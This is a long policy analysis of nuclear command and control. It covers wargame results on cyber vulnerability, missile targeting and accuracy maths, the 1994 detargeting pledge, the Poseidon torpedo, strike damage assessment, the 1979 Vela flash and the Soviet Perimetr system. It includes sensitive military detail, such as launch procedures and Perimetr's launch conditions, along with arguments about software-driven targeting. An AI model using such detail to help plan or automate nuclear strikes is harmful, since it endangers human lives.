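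The researchers randomly gave each team one of four situations. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably block the neighbour's nuclear launches for an unknown time. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams faced both conditions or neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour had seized a disputed region after stirring up an uprising there. In the second, it had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote response plans but did not play against a live opponent.

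| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had a cyber weapon, own network secure | 41% | 21% |
| Had a cyber weapon, own network vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| No cyber weapon, own network vulnerable | 28% | 0% |
| No cyber weapon, own network secure | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the only teams that used them were ones that could attack the neighbour's network. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 percent is roughly six teams and 11 percent roughly three, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The difference between teams with and without a cyber weapon is more convincing.

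Among the teams in the games that had a vulnerable network and no cyber weapon, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some of them doubted that their own weapons would work. These results do not support the usual fear that a country with a vulnerable network will strike first, before it loses the ability to strike.

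Many teams responded to vulnerability by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automating retaliation, giving up human control to try to guarantee a response. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. Another wanted to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its strategic forces.

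The game was designed as a worst case. Schneider and colleagues consider such an effective cyber weapon unlikely unless the target has a highly centralised network with very few backups. People may also be readier to automate retaliation in a game than in office. Even so, a real government that doubted it could reach its forces might reason as the players did.

The researchers recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more paths between them. An attacker would then be less confident of cutting everything off, and the defender would have less need to delegate or automate. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article, explains why governments don't simply build such networks. A few large hubs are cheaper, faster and easier to control, and states deliberately limit the number of places that can issue a nuclear order so that no rogue official can issue one. A dense network is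 also harder to understand, which raises the risk of accidents. If it carries conventional military traffic as well, an enemy might attack it during a conventional war and seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

A state can avoid part of this conflict by adding communication links without adding people who can give the order. Software that reroutes messages could make such a network practical to run, and leaders who trusted their orders to get through would have less reason to remove the crews from the launch process. Operators would still need to know which parts of the network were working, because an automatic repair that hid the damage could leave them trusting a link that had already failed.

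## Targeting and launch, from retargeted missiles to the Poseidon torpedo

A Minuteman crew does not choose its targets, which other people selected long before the crew received a launch order. After accepting the order, the crew enters the number of a war plan, and each missile takes its target and flight path from files already stored in its computer, according to *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (Blair, 2007).

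### Why planners choose targets years ahead

A prepared strike option is a set of weapons, already assigned to targets, that a president can order as a whole. Planning begins with the president's guidance on what nuclear weapons are for. The secretary of defense adds detail, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turns this guidance into instructions for the commands that write the plans. Planners then decide how much to target an enemy's forces (counterforce) and how much to target the industries and institutions that support its war effort (countervalue).

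Much of the moral judgement lies in details that a president would never have time to discuss. Planners measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons should land. If misses scatter evenly in all directions, in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance of landing within a distance R of the aim point is

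P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose a warhead has to land within 200 metres of a bunker to destroy it. A missile with a CEP of 200 metres has a 50 percent chance of doing this, and one with a CEP of 100 metres has a 94 percent chance. Planners could also reach 94 percent with the less accurate missile by using a warhead that destroys the bunker from 400 metres away, but that warhead would need roughly eight times the explosive yield and would kill far more people nearby. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, planners can also limit unintended damage by moving the aim point away from the centre of the target or changing the height of the explosion.

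For each option, planners also have to coordinate when weapons arrive, which countries they fly over and which submarine or silo covers each target. They may assign weapons from different platforms to a single target, so that it is still hit if one fails. A late change to one target can therefore disrupt the plan for others. This work is slow, so planners do it in peacetime, when they have time to check each other's assumptions but don't know what war they are planning for.

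### The detargeting agreement of 1994

In January 1994, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other by 30 May. They promised that their countries would no longer operate nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries", according to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994).

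Three of the four American missile types then held no targeting information, according to *Mutual Detargeting*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The fourth, Minuteman III, had an older computer that needed a constant reference for its alignment, so the Air Force aimed it at targets in the open ocean. Russia put its missiles on what its military called a "zero flight plan".

FAS says both countries could restore the targets in "seconds to minutes". Blair thought the 1994 change had not added a single second to an American launch, because crews had always entered a war plan as part of the procedure. They would still do so, and the missiles would take their targets from that plan whatever their peacetime setting.

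Supporters valued the agreement as a symbol of better relations and as protection against accidents, since a missile launched by mistake would not hit a strategic target. Critics thought that nobody could verify the change and that it had no practical military significance. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) reports both views. Blair also disputed the protection against accidents. He gave this account of what would happen in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997).

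| Type of launch | American missile | Russian missile |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Flies to its wartime target | Flies to its wartime target |
| Accidental | Lands in the ocean | Switches back to its main wartime target |
| Unauthorised | Whoever launches it could easily restore a wartime target | Switches back to its main wartime target |

Blair concluded that the pledge had not significantly affected the risk or the consequences of an accidental launch. But his own account suggests that it made the consequences much less severe for American missiles, because they would land in the ocean instead of hitting Russia. His case is stronger for Russian missiles, if he was right about how they worked. He had testified that their wartime targets were still in their memory. But when Yeltsin extended the pledge to the rest of NATO in 1997, Russian officials said the missiles' targeting programs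 would be erased, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Outsiders could not check, because the agreement had no provision for verification.

Detargeting could not protect against a launch on a false warning, because the president would order that launch deliberately and the crews would enter a war plan as they would in a real attack.

The agreement also shows that a safeguard is weak if it exists only as a computer setting. Automation let crews load targets quickly, so a promise not to load them was quick to reverse. In 1997 Yeltsin accidentally offered a stronger measure when he announced that Russia would remove the warheads from the missiles, but his aides quickly corrected him. Crews would have needed much longer to put warheads back, and inspectors could have checked whether the missiles carried them.

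### Blair's ten-second claim

Blair testified that the General Staff, Russia's central military command, could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim all of the country's silo missiles at the United States in ten seconds. He said the General Staff could also launch land-based missiles remotely from war rooms around Moscow, bypassing the crews.

The ten seconds cover only the retargeting, and Blair did not say how long a remote launch would take. He put the whole Russian response, from the first warning to the release of the missiles, at 15 minutes, including three or four minutes to detect the attack and another three or four for the leaders to decide.

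The evidence for the ten-second figure is also thin. Blair attributed the details to his own research and named no document or test. The figure applied to missiles in silos, not to those on submarines or mobile launchers, and his testimony is now almost thirty years old. He added that the United States could re-aim its missiles just as quickly.

Remote launch is better supported. In January 1995, General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, said on American television that his weapons could be "retargeted and launched from this war room", most of them within minutes. A congressional chronology, *Russian nuclear missile de-targeting and the presidential narrative* (1997), records the interview. Sergeyev had an obvious reason to make his forces sound formidable, but he was in a position to know, and "minutes" is a more believable time for retargeting and launching together.

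Remote launch matters more than the ten seconds because it takes away the crews' chance to question an order. Only a few people, all in the war room, would still take part in the launch. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair describes tight central control as a core value of Russian military culture, and remote launch fits it well. A government that fears disobedience has less to worry about if crews cannot prevent a launch. According to Blair's 1997 testimony, the Soviet Union tested a link in the early 1980s that would have let political leaders launch some missiles without the General Staff. The link was meant to save a few minutes if American missiles based in Europe were about to kill the leadership.

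### Changing targets during a war

Prepared options go out of date once a war begins, for example when the enemy has already emptied the targeted silos. Adaptive targeting means updating and reordering the target list as new intelligence arrives or conditions change. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to have a vital role in it, though secondary to its role in warning and decision support.

In their description, software combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence with a database of known targets. It ranks the targets by threat, strategic importance and current position, and may suggest moving a weapon from one target to another. It could also prepare the technical data for firing. Targeting officers review the changes and approve or override them, and secure networks carry the new targets to the forces. Aboard ships and submarines, a shared computer network could pass the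 data to the weapon systems without anyone copying it by hand.

The account is less clear about when a human checks the changes. Saltini and colleagues write that the system "automatically adjusts the target priority list", but also that officers approve changes before anyone carries them out. Both can be true if the software reorders the list and people approve only the final result. In that case, an officer might never see a target that the software had moved from third place to three-hundredth. An officer approving a new target in a war might also have minutes to consider the people who live near it, compared with the months planners have in peacetime.

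Hruby and Miller imagine a more ambitious system that would choose among attack plans just before launch. It might select the plan most likely to get past missile defences, or the one that would achieve the most important military objectives. These goals can conflict, so somebody would have to decide how the software should weigh them. They point out that the software would optimise the attack without requiring anyone to think about what the attack would do.

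Mobile missiles are the hardest targets. Horowitz and colleagues think machine learning could in principle help find and track them by sorting through large amounts of data, but they stress that a strike meant to disarm an enemy would need this information in real time. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to reach it. The launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres if the terrain allows it to move freely. A warhead that destroys launchers within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so covering the whole area would take more than 40 warheads. Better recognition software would solve this problem only if sensors kept following the launcher and somebody could redirect the weapon in flight.

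Software could also mistake ordinary lorries for launchers. If it classified vehicles correctly 99 percent of the time and searched an area with 50 launchers and 10,000 lorries, it would flag about 50 launchers and 100 lorries, so two-thirds of its target list would be wrong. Analysts could remove many of the errors, but a deadline would give them less time.

A retaliating state can accept some misses, but a state that wants to disarm its enemy has to hit every launcher. Even very good software would probably not find them all. If it had a 90 percent chance of finding each of 50 launchers, independently of the others, it would find all 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

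### What crews do and what the missile does

After a Minuteman crew has checked that the order is genuine, the two officers insert their launch keys and enter the war plan number. They then arm the warheads by entering a code from the order, and turn their keys at the same time to send the fire command to the unmanned silos. According to Blair, the whole procedure, including opening the safes and checking the order, takes one to two minutes.

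He estimated in 2007 that it took about twelve minutes on a submarine. The crew needs a firing key from a safe inside another safe, and the launch order supplies the code to open it. The missiles' gyroscopes have to spin up, and the onboard computer loads the targets and arms the warheads. Further signals open the hatches and ignite the steam generators that push the missiles to the surface.

From then on, the missile guides itself. It has no contact with its operators, so it is autonomous in the sense that nobody controls it in flight. But people set its target and course, and its guidance system only corrects deviations from that course. Hruby and Miller define a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without meaningful human control, and a ballistic missile does not meet that definition. A fully autonomous nuclear weapon could, for example, change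 its trajectory, avoid interceptors, loiter, find a target or return home without human involvement. Hruby and Miller found that no country had such a weapon in 2021.

The missile's operators nevertheless cannot intervene once it has left the silo, so any earlier mistake becomes permanent. The engines burn for only a few minutes and the warheads then coast, so there is no way to turn them around. The only way to recall a missile would be to destroy it in flight. Engineers could build in a receiver for a self-destruct command, but an enemy who obtained the code could then destroy the entire retaliatory strike, and even the suspicion of this would weaken deterrence. States therefore have a strong military reason to build missiles that accept no commands after launch, even from their owners. A delayed launch order like the one Falcone and colleagues favour gives a president a chance to cancel,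 but only until the missile leaves.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a very large, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018, along with a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. A submarine would release Poseidon far from the target, and the torpedo would travel the rest of the way without a crew.

Published claims about the Poseidon's performance differ. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives a range of up to 10,000 kilometres, an operating depth of about 1,000 metres and a speed that could reach 100 knots. 凤凰网's *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gives a speed of 60 to 70 knots. Even at these speeds, a 10,000-kilometre journey would take two to four days. How hard the torpedo would be to detect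 is also unknown, and NATO's sonar might easily find a noisy one, according to Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*.

Putin announced a successful Poseidon test on 29 October 2025. A year later, according to 凤凰网, trials were continuing, probably from the research submarine Belgorod. Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that Khabarovsk, the submarine built to carry Poseidon in regular service, began sea trials in the White Sea in August 2026. Khabarovsk can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes, and the navy may receive it within a year or two. Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030. These trials reveal little about how Poseidon's software would behave on a real mission.

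Poseidon would need less autonomy after release against a fixed target, such as a port or naval base, than against a moving one. Hruby and Miller infer from the weapon's large yield that it would probably be launched with a fixed detonation point, and they judge it to be semi-autonomous, though they could not verify this. It would still have to navigate for days without satellite positioning, and it is unclear whether it would follow a programmed route or detect and avoid obstacles by itself.

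The Russian military analyst Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that Poseidon could also attack groups of ships. A fleet moving at 25 knots could travel more than 2,000 kilometres in the two days that Poseidon might need to arrive, so a fixed detonation point would be useless. The torpedo would need updates from its operators or would have to find the ships itself. In that case, it would also have to distinguish an enemy fleet from a neutral one or a convoy of merchant ships.

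Boltenkov also said that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean, start immediately when it received a signal, and then carry out its mission. This claim matters more for human control because, if true, Poseidon could be a weapon on patrol with nobody aboard. There is no public evidence that Russia has tested this. Sending the signal would also be difficult, because seawater blocks most radio waves. Very-low-frequency transmitters can reach submarines only down to a limited depth, so a Poseidon at 1,000 metres would probably need another link, such as a buoy or an underwater sound signal.

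### From the moment of launch to the moment of deployment

A missile submarine also spends months at sea with armed weapons, but its crew still take part in the launch. They can notice that a message makes no sense, fix a fault or bring the weapons home. With an uncrewed carrier, the last people to handle the weapon are those who send it out.

| Carrier | Human control after it leaves base |
|---|---|
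| Crewed submarine | The crew must act to launch |
| Uncrewed carrier that waits for a signal | People far away must send the order, but nobody aboard can question it |
| Uncrewed carrier that attacks when set conditions arise | People can only cancel the attack, and only if a link works |

With the second type, a person still decides to launch, provided the software never accepts noise or a forged message as an order. With the third, the main human decision comes at deployment, which might happen in peacetime, weeks before a crisis. Launch crews judge a single order when it arrives, whereas the officers who send the carrier out would have to anticipate every situation it might meet and specify in advance what should count as a reason to attack.

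For example, designers of an uncrewed carrier have to write into its software what it does if it loses contact for a week. If it attacks, a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war. If it comes home or shuts down, an enemy could disarm it by jamming the link. If it waits, contact may never return. The always/never requirement leaves no good option.

A longer patrol also gives software more time to fail, and a month at sea is 1,440 times as long as a half-hour missile flight. To illustrate with invented figures, if each carrier had a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of a serious loss of control and a country kept 20 at sea all year, the chance of at least one such failure that year would be about 21 percent. Most failures would presumably not cause an explosion, but even a lost warhead would be a serious incident.

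### The case for uncrewed carriers, and the proposed ban

The main attraction is survivability. A state that fears losing its missiles in a first strike could hide uncrewed carriers at sea or keep armed drones in the air for long periods. Weapons that manoeuvre or take deep underwater routes could also avoid missile defences. Hruby and Miller suggest that these capabilities might make a state more confident that it could retaliate, which would be stabilising. They also think that weapons that locate targets more precisely could let states manage with fewer or smaller warheads.

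Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a small group of trusted people could control them. Such a regime would value uncrewed carriers because there would be no crew to refuse an order.

Some uncrewed carriers could also be recalled, unlike ballistic missiles. A drone bomber could in principle return to base after a false alarm, and a torpedo that takes days to arrive would leave time to reconsider. But recall requires a communication link that works during a nuclear war. This requirement also conflicts with survivability, because a carrier is easiest to hide when it is deep, silent and hard to contact.

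Such a link would also give hackers a way in. Cutting it would not remove the risk, because false satellite-positioning signals can divert a drone, and jamming equipment is cheap. The carrier's sensors could misidentify a target or an attacker. Hruby and Miller add that militaries are developing autonomous systems before agreeing on how to test them. They also worry that other states, unable to predict what a weapon that loiters or changes course would do, might assume the worst.

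Survivability is a weak reason to build weapons like Poseidon for countries that already have missile submarines hidden at sea. Poseidon adds little to Russia's ability to retaliate unless American defences or submarine-hunting improve a great deal, and it would arrive days after the missiles. The argument is stronger for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might find, but such a state would probably have less money for testing and fewer secure links to the vehicles carrying its warheads.

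The United States had no plans in 2021 to make its nuclear delivery vehicles autonomous. The Air Force was designing its B-21 bomber to fly without a crew on some missions, but only non-nuclear ones. China had not stated its intentions.

In their paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that year, Hruby and Miller called for a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until the technology is better understood and proven. An agreement could still permit some semi-autonomous ones. They also discuss a narrower proposal by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller prefer the broader ban for now, partly because they think it would be easier to verify.

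That advantage is doubtful, because a Poseidon with a fixed detonation point could look identical from the outside to one that hunts for ships, just as a detargeted missile looks the same as a targeted one. Inspectors would need access to the software, which its owner could change after they left. A rule against sending out nuclear-armed vehicles without a crew would cover fewer dangers, but others could at least partly observe compliance, for example by watching what a submarine loads in port. It would also keep people aboard during the long patrol, when an uncrewed vehicle would be hardest to supervise.

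## Engagement assessment and the unexplained flash of 1979

Operators lose contact with a ballistic missile when it leaves the silo. Before the president can decide whether to strike again, hold back or stop, staff need other evidence of which weapons arrived, what they destroyed and what the enemy can still use.

The U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes between a strike's physical and functional effects. A command bunker might survive intact but be useless because its antennas are gone, or it might collapse while its staff carry on working from a lorry. Photographs can show the physical damage, but analysts might need intercepted radio traffic to learn whether anyone is still giving orders.

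### Expected damage and actual damage

Before a strike, planners have only a damage expectancy, which is a probability. The Nautilus Institute warns that the way STRATCOM estimates the performance of its weapons and command procedures could give commanders false confidence that a strike will go as planned. Even from a perfectly accurate estimate, commanders could not tell which targets had survived.

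Suppose a country fires one warhead at each of 100 targets. As in the earlier example, each warhead has a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 90 percent chance of doing enough damage if it does, which gives a damage expectancy of 0.81. The strike should destroy about 81 targets and leave 19. About 10 of those would survive because no warhead exploded there, and about 9 would survive an explosion. The table shows what a second strike would involve, with the same odds for each new warhead.

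| What staff know after the first strike | Warheads in the second strike | Targets left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | About 4 |
| Where explosions happened | 10 | About 11 |
| Which targets survived | 19 | About 4 |

Good assessment would save 81 warheads here and spare the people near 81 targets a second explosion. In 1980, officials in Jimmy Carter's White House envisaged a long nuclear war in which intelligence systems would provide this kind of "look-shoot-look" capability, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). A president could also conclude from the same information that no remaining target was worth hitting.

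### Why this stage matters for ending a war

Engagement assessment gets little attention, probably because most people who study nuclear command want to prevent a war, and by this stage prevention has failed. Assessment also seems pointless if both sides have already fired everything.

Even Global Zero's timeline of a huge Russian attack leaves at least seven hours between the American missile strikes and the first bomber attacks. In that time, the president could learn what the missiles had done and call the bombers back. In a limited war, both sides would have far more weapons they could withhold.

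A ceasefire would also depend on assessment. Suppose two leaders agree to stop firing, and twenty minutes later another warhead explodes. The enemy might have broken the agreement, or a submarine crew might not have received the order to stop. Sensors could show where the warhead exploded, but not which of these had happened. A missed order would be quite plausible, because the Defense Department expects nuclear explosions to disrupt some communication links for minutes to hours.

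### How the United States detects nuclear explosions

Satellites can detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere almost immediately. Instruments on the ground and at sea monitor for seismic waves, pressure waves in the air and sound in the ocean. Aircraft and ground stations collect radioactive debris, which is strong evidence of a nuclear explosion but can take days to find. Assessment in the first minutes of a war would therefore rely heavily on satellites.

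The United States puts detonation sensors on satellites that also serve other purposes. A U.S. Air Force budget document described plans for a mobile ground system that would combine detonation data from GPS navigation satellites and the older missile-warning satellites. A U.S. Space Force directive (2022) assigns missile warning and detonation detection to the same units. This makes it easier to connect an explosion with the missile that caused it, but one damaged ground station could disrupt both tasks.

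The STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed requires some of the detection equipment to keep working throughout a nuclear war, though its performance may decline as conditions worsen. Outside North America, regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. STRATCOM's commander assesses nuclear explosions above the atmosphere and takes over if a regional command cannot perform its role.

The instruction also requires staff to assess each detonation, even if they have already confirmed earlier missile launches or detonations. This rule is useful because people who know a war has begun may accept every later report without checking it.

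Counting explosions could also be difficult. The warning network sends each report over both a fast link and a slower one that is more likely to survive, and a computer deletes the second copy. If the computer failed to delete the duplicate, one explosion could look like two. If it deleted too much, staff could miss the second of two warheads aimed at the same target.

Detonation sensors can also serve as a trigger for retaliation, as they do in Perimetr.

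### The double flash of 22 September 1979

Shortly before one in the morning, Greenwich time, on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. It was one of a series of satellites built to detect secret nuclear tests. It was ten years old and more than two years past the end of its design lifetime (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*).

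A double flash normally means a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Wright and De Geer explain the physics in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. The explosion creates a fireball and a shock front, which glows more brightly as it grows and then fades as it cools. The shock front at first hides the hotter gas inside, but it becomes transparent as it expands and cools further, and light from the interior then produces a second peak. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99 percent of the energy. Natural events might match either the brightness or the timing, but not both.

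The satellite could not locate the flash within its field of view. Analysts narrowed the area mainly by ruling out places covered by other satellites, none of which had recorded a flash. Carter wrote in his diary that day that the cause was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing".

The CIA asked three scientists for an early opinion, and they found the signal consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design American nuclear weapons. Garwin recalls in *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that he told the officials it was too soon to know. They replied that they had to tell the president something, so he said he would bet two to one on an explosion.

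### The White House panel

Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, led by Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel started work in November and had reached tentative conclusions by January. In June 1980, *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980) reported that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", although the panel could not rule one out.

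He gave three reasons: nobody had found persuasive evidence from other sources, Vela satellites had earlier recorded non-nuclear signals that shared some features with nuclear ones, and the 1979 signal differed from those of known explosions.

This difference concerned the satellite's two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. For a distant explosion, a given reading on one should always go with a particular reading on the other. The readings matched those from earlier explosions during the first pulse but not the second, which suggested that the light came from something close to the satellite. The panel thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

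A panel member told a journalist that the group first put the odds at four to one in favour of an explosion and ended at four to one against. By Bayes' theorem, that change is justified only if the evidence they saw was 16 times as likely without an explosion as with one. Garwin still considered the final odds reasonable in 2019.

Scientists at the weapons laboratories and officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency disagreed with the panel. Jack Varona, a senior official at the agency, called its report a "whitewash" due to "political considerations", according to a State Department memorandum, Martin (1980), *Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979*. There was a political motive for doubt, because proof of an Israeli test could have wrecked the peace treaty Carter had just negotiated between Israel and Egypt, but that motive is not evidence of what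 caused the flash. Garwin also says he saw no pressure and that the members he knew well would have resigned rather than slant their findings.

### The later evidence for a test

Wright and De Geer weakened the panel's technical argument in 2017. They found that the two sensors' readings also drifted apart during the second pulse of confirmed explosions, though usually later than in 1979. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with signals from 12 known explosions, but had cut off each of those 12 where the readings began to drift apart. Wright and De Geer also argue that the satellite's shape would have sent most debris from a meteoroid impact away from the sensors' view.

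In their second paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) looked for evidence that did not depend on the satellite. They report that researchers had found iodine-131, a short-lived product of nuclear fission, in the thyroids of some Australian sheep. The sheep could have grazed under fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean. The Naval Research Laboratory had also detected underwater sounds that it traced to the area around South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

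This evidence has gaps. American aircraft searched for fallout and found none, and an apparent detection in New Zealand rainwater was a false alarm. The laboratory's report on the underwater sounds is still classified. Garwin thinks the sound data could be decisive, but says outsiders would need the details to judge them.

A nuclear test now seems the more likely explanation, because the meteoroid theory has weakened and two other kinds of evidence support a test. Burr and Cohen also favour this view, but say the debate is still open.

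### What the case means for wartime

Satellites would probably recognise a nuclear explosion more easily during a war than in the 1979 case, when the flash came from a remote ocean and only one ageing satellite detected it. A wartime explosion would probably be larger and within view of several satellites, at a place and time that matched the path of a known missile. Staff would also have much more reason to expect one.

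The 1979 case is more relevant when the evidence is incomplete or a sensor behaves strangely, which would be common after an attack on the network. Excellent scientists worked for months without settling whether one explosion had happened. Wartime staff might have minutes to judge dozens of explosions and estimate the damage. Like Garwin, they might have to give the president a guess. People relaying that guess could easily drop the uncertainty and report "two to one" as "yes".

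Detection thresholds would also need more thought for wartime use, because no single threshold suits every purpose. Press was content that the satellite, if it had failed, had given a false alarm rather than missed a real explosion, and wanted thresholds kept low for that reason. Low thresholds make sense for monitoring a test ban, where a false alarm leads only to an investigation. In a war, a false report of an enemy explosion could lead to retaliation. When a country assesses its own strikes, a missed explosion could lead it to attack a destroyed target again, while a false detection could lead it to spare a target that was still working.

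### Automatic assessment and repeat strikes

Software could do much of the routine work by matching each reported explosion with the weapon due at that place and time, removing duplicate reports and listing the weapons that seemed to be missing. People could not do this quickly for hundreds of warheads, and the software would not have to decide anything about the war.

The software could also use each explosion's size and position and the target's vulnerability number to estimate the damage. But planners would have used the same number to choose the weapon. If engineers had underestimated a bunker's strength, planners would have assigned too weak a warhead, and the software would wrongly report the bunker destroyed. Staff would need separate evidence, such as new satellite images, to find the mistake. A display should therefore show whether "destroyed" is based on damage somebody has seen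 or only on a model's prediction.

The software could go further and propose a list of targets for a second strike. This could help if staff reviewed the list and the president decided whether to use it. It would be dangerous if the system could also assign more weapons and launch them, because it would then fire, look for damage, fire again at anything that seemed to have survived, and repeat this without a new human decision.

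Small errors would add up in such a cycle. Suppose the system recognises a destroyed target only 70 percent of the time and strikes again whenever it does not. If each check is independent, the system will fire about 35 unnecessary warheads at the 81 targets that the first strike destroyed. If no surviving sensor covers a target, the system will keep firing at it until the weapons run out or somebody intervenes. The enemy would see each repeat strike as a new attack and might well abandon any attempt to negotiate.

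A president would still have ordered the first strike, so an official could claim that a human had authorised everything that followed. To prevent this, a state could require the president to order each further strike separately. The software could prepare options, but no weapon would launch on its assessment alone. If the president did nothing, the attacks would stop.

The military drawback of this rule is that surviving enemy missiles could launch while the forces waited for a president who might be dead or out of contact. A state could reduce the risk by naming successors and building communication links that would survive an attack, without handing the decision to software. Some delay would remain, but it is easier to justify for a repeat strike than for launch under attack, because submarines at sea can wait and the enemy already knows that the country will retaliate.

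The rule would also have to define a "further strike". A single war plan can include missiles that arrive within an hour and bombers that attack much later, so a president could approve both before anyone had assessed the first explosion. Requiring a second order before the bombers fire would give the president a chance to use what staff had learned in the meantime.

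## Perimetr, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership

A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders before they can order a response. If it succeeds, the country's surviving missiles may never receive a launch order. The Soviet Union built Perimetr to get a launch order to its missiles even after such a strike. Russia still operates the system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand.

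Tight control made the Soviet Union especially vulnerable to decapitation. As Blair (1993) explains in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the General Staff held unlock codes that kept lower commanders from launching without authority. Every launch therefore depended on a few people around Moscow, and an attack that destroyed the General Staff could have left crews with intact missiles they could not fire.

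Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons specialists for a Pentagon study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that virtually all of them had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. In the 1960s, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other commanders thought retaliation after a surprise attack would be nearly impossible, so they wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an attack coming. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin strongly opposed both striking first and launching on warning. Political leaders later pressed the military to make retaliation possible instead, with stronger silos, better warning and a command system that could survive an attack.

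### Command rockets and the 1984 test

The central part of that command system was the command rocket, a missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. It broadcasts a launch order to other missiles as it flies over them. An attacker can destroy antennas and cables on the ground, but a rocket high above the country can reach a huge area for a short time. For a transmitter at height h, the distance along the ground to the horizon is

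d = R × arccos(R / (R + h))

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. An aircraft at 10 kilometres has a direct line to receivers within about 360 kilometres. A rocket at 1,000 kilometres, a height that long-range missiles can reach, has a direct line to receivers within about 3,400.

Development began in 1974, and flight tests of the command rocket began in 1979. The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual in them. Blair later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that the first missile had launched the second. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, had activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space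 to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

The test showed that an order could travel from a radio station to a missile without action by the missile's crew. Blair doesn't report whether the exercise simulated nuclear explosions or who at the radio station did what, so the test reveals little about how the decision to send the order would have been made.

Perimetr went on combat duty in 1985, according to a West Hawaii Today article (2012) about Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had the job of fixing the then-troubled system. The Russian Defence Ministry gives the year as 1986, perhaps because test flights continued until then.

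Yarynich is also one of the main sources on how Perimetr works. He later wrote a book on nuclear command. In *C3*, Dill (2015) reported putting the book online from a copy that Blair had lent. The two best-known accounts of Perimetr, Yarynich's and Blair's, therefore come from men who knew each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The other important evidence is the set of interviews by Hines and colleagues, in which former officials contradicted one another.

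### The conditions for a launch

Yarynich described Perimetr as a chain of if-then rules. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe the same order of events.

In a crisis, a senior official first has to switch the system on. In Blair's account, the General Staff does this by sending a message to a radio bunker at Chekhov, about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, so the bunker can't produce a valid launch order without it.

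Once active, the system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detects one, it checks whether a communication link to the General Staff still works. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that somebody with the proper authority is still alive. If the link has failed, launch authority passes to duty officers in a protected bunker, who can then launch the command rockets without higher approval.

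A buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, in silos or on mobile launchers. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets transmit the order and the unlock codes directly to the missiles, and modern missiles fire without any action by their crews.

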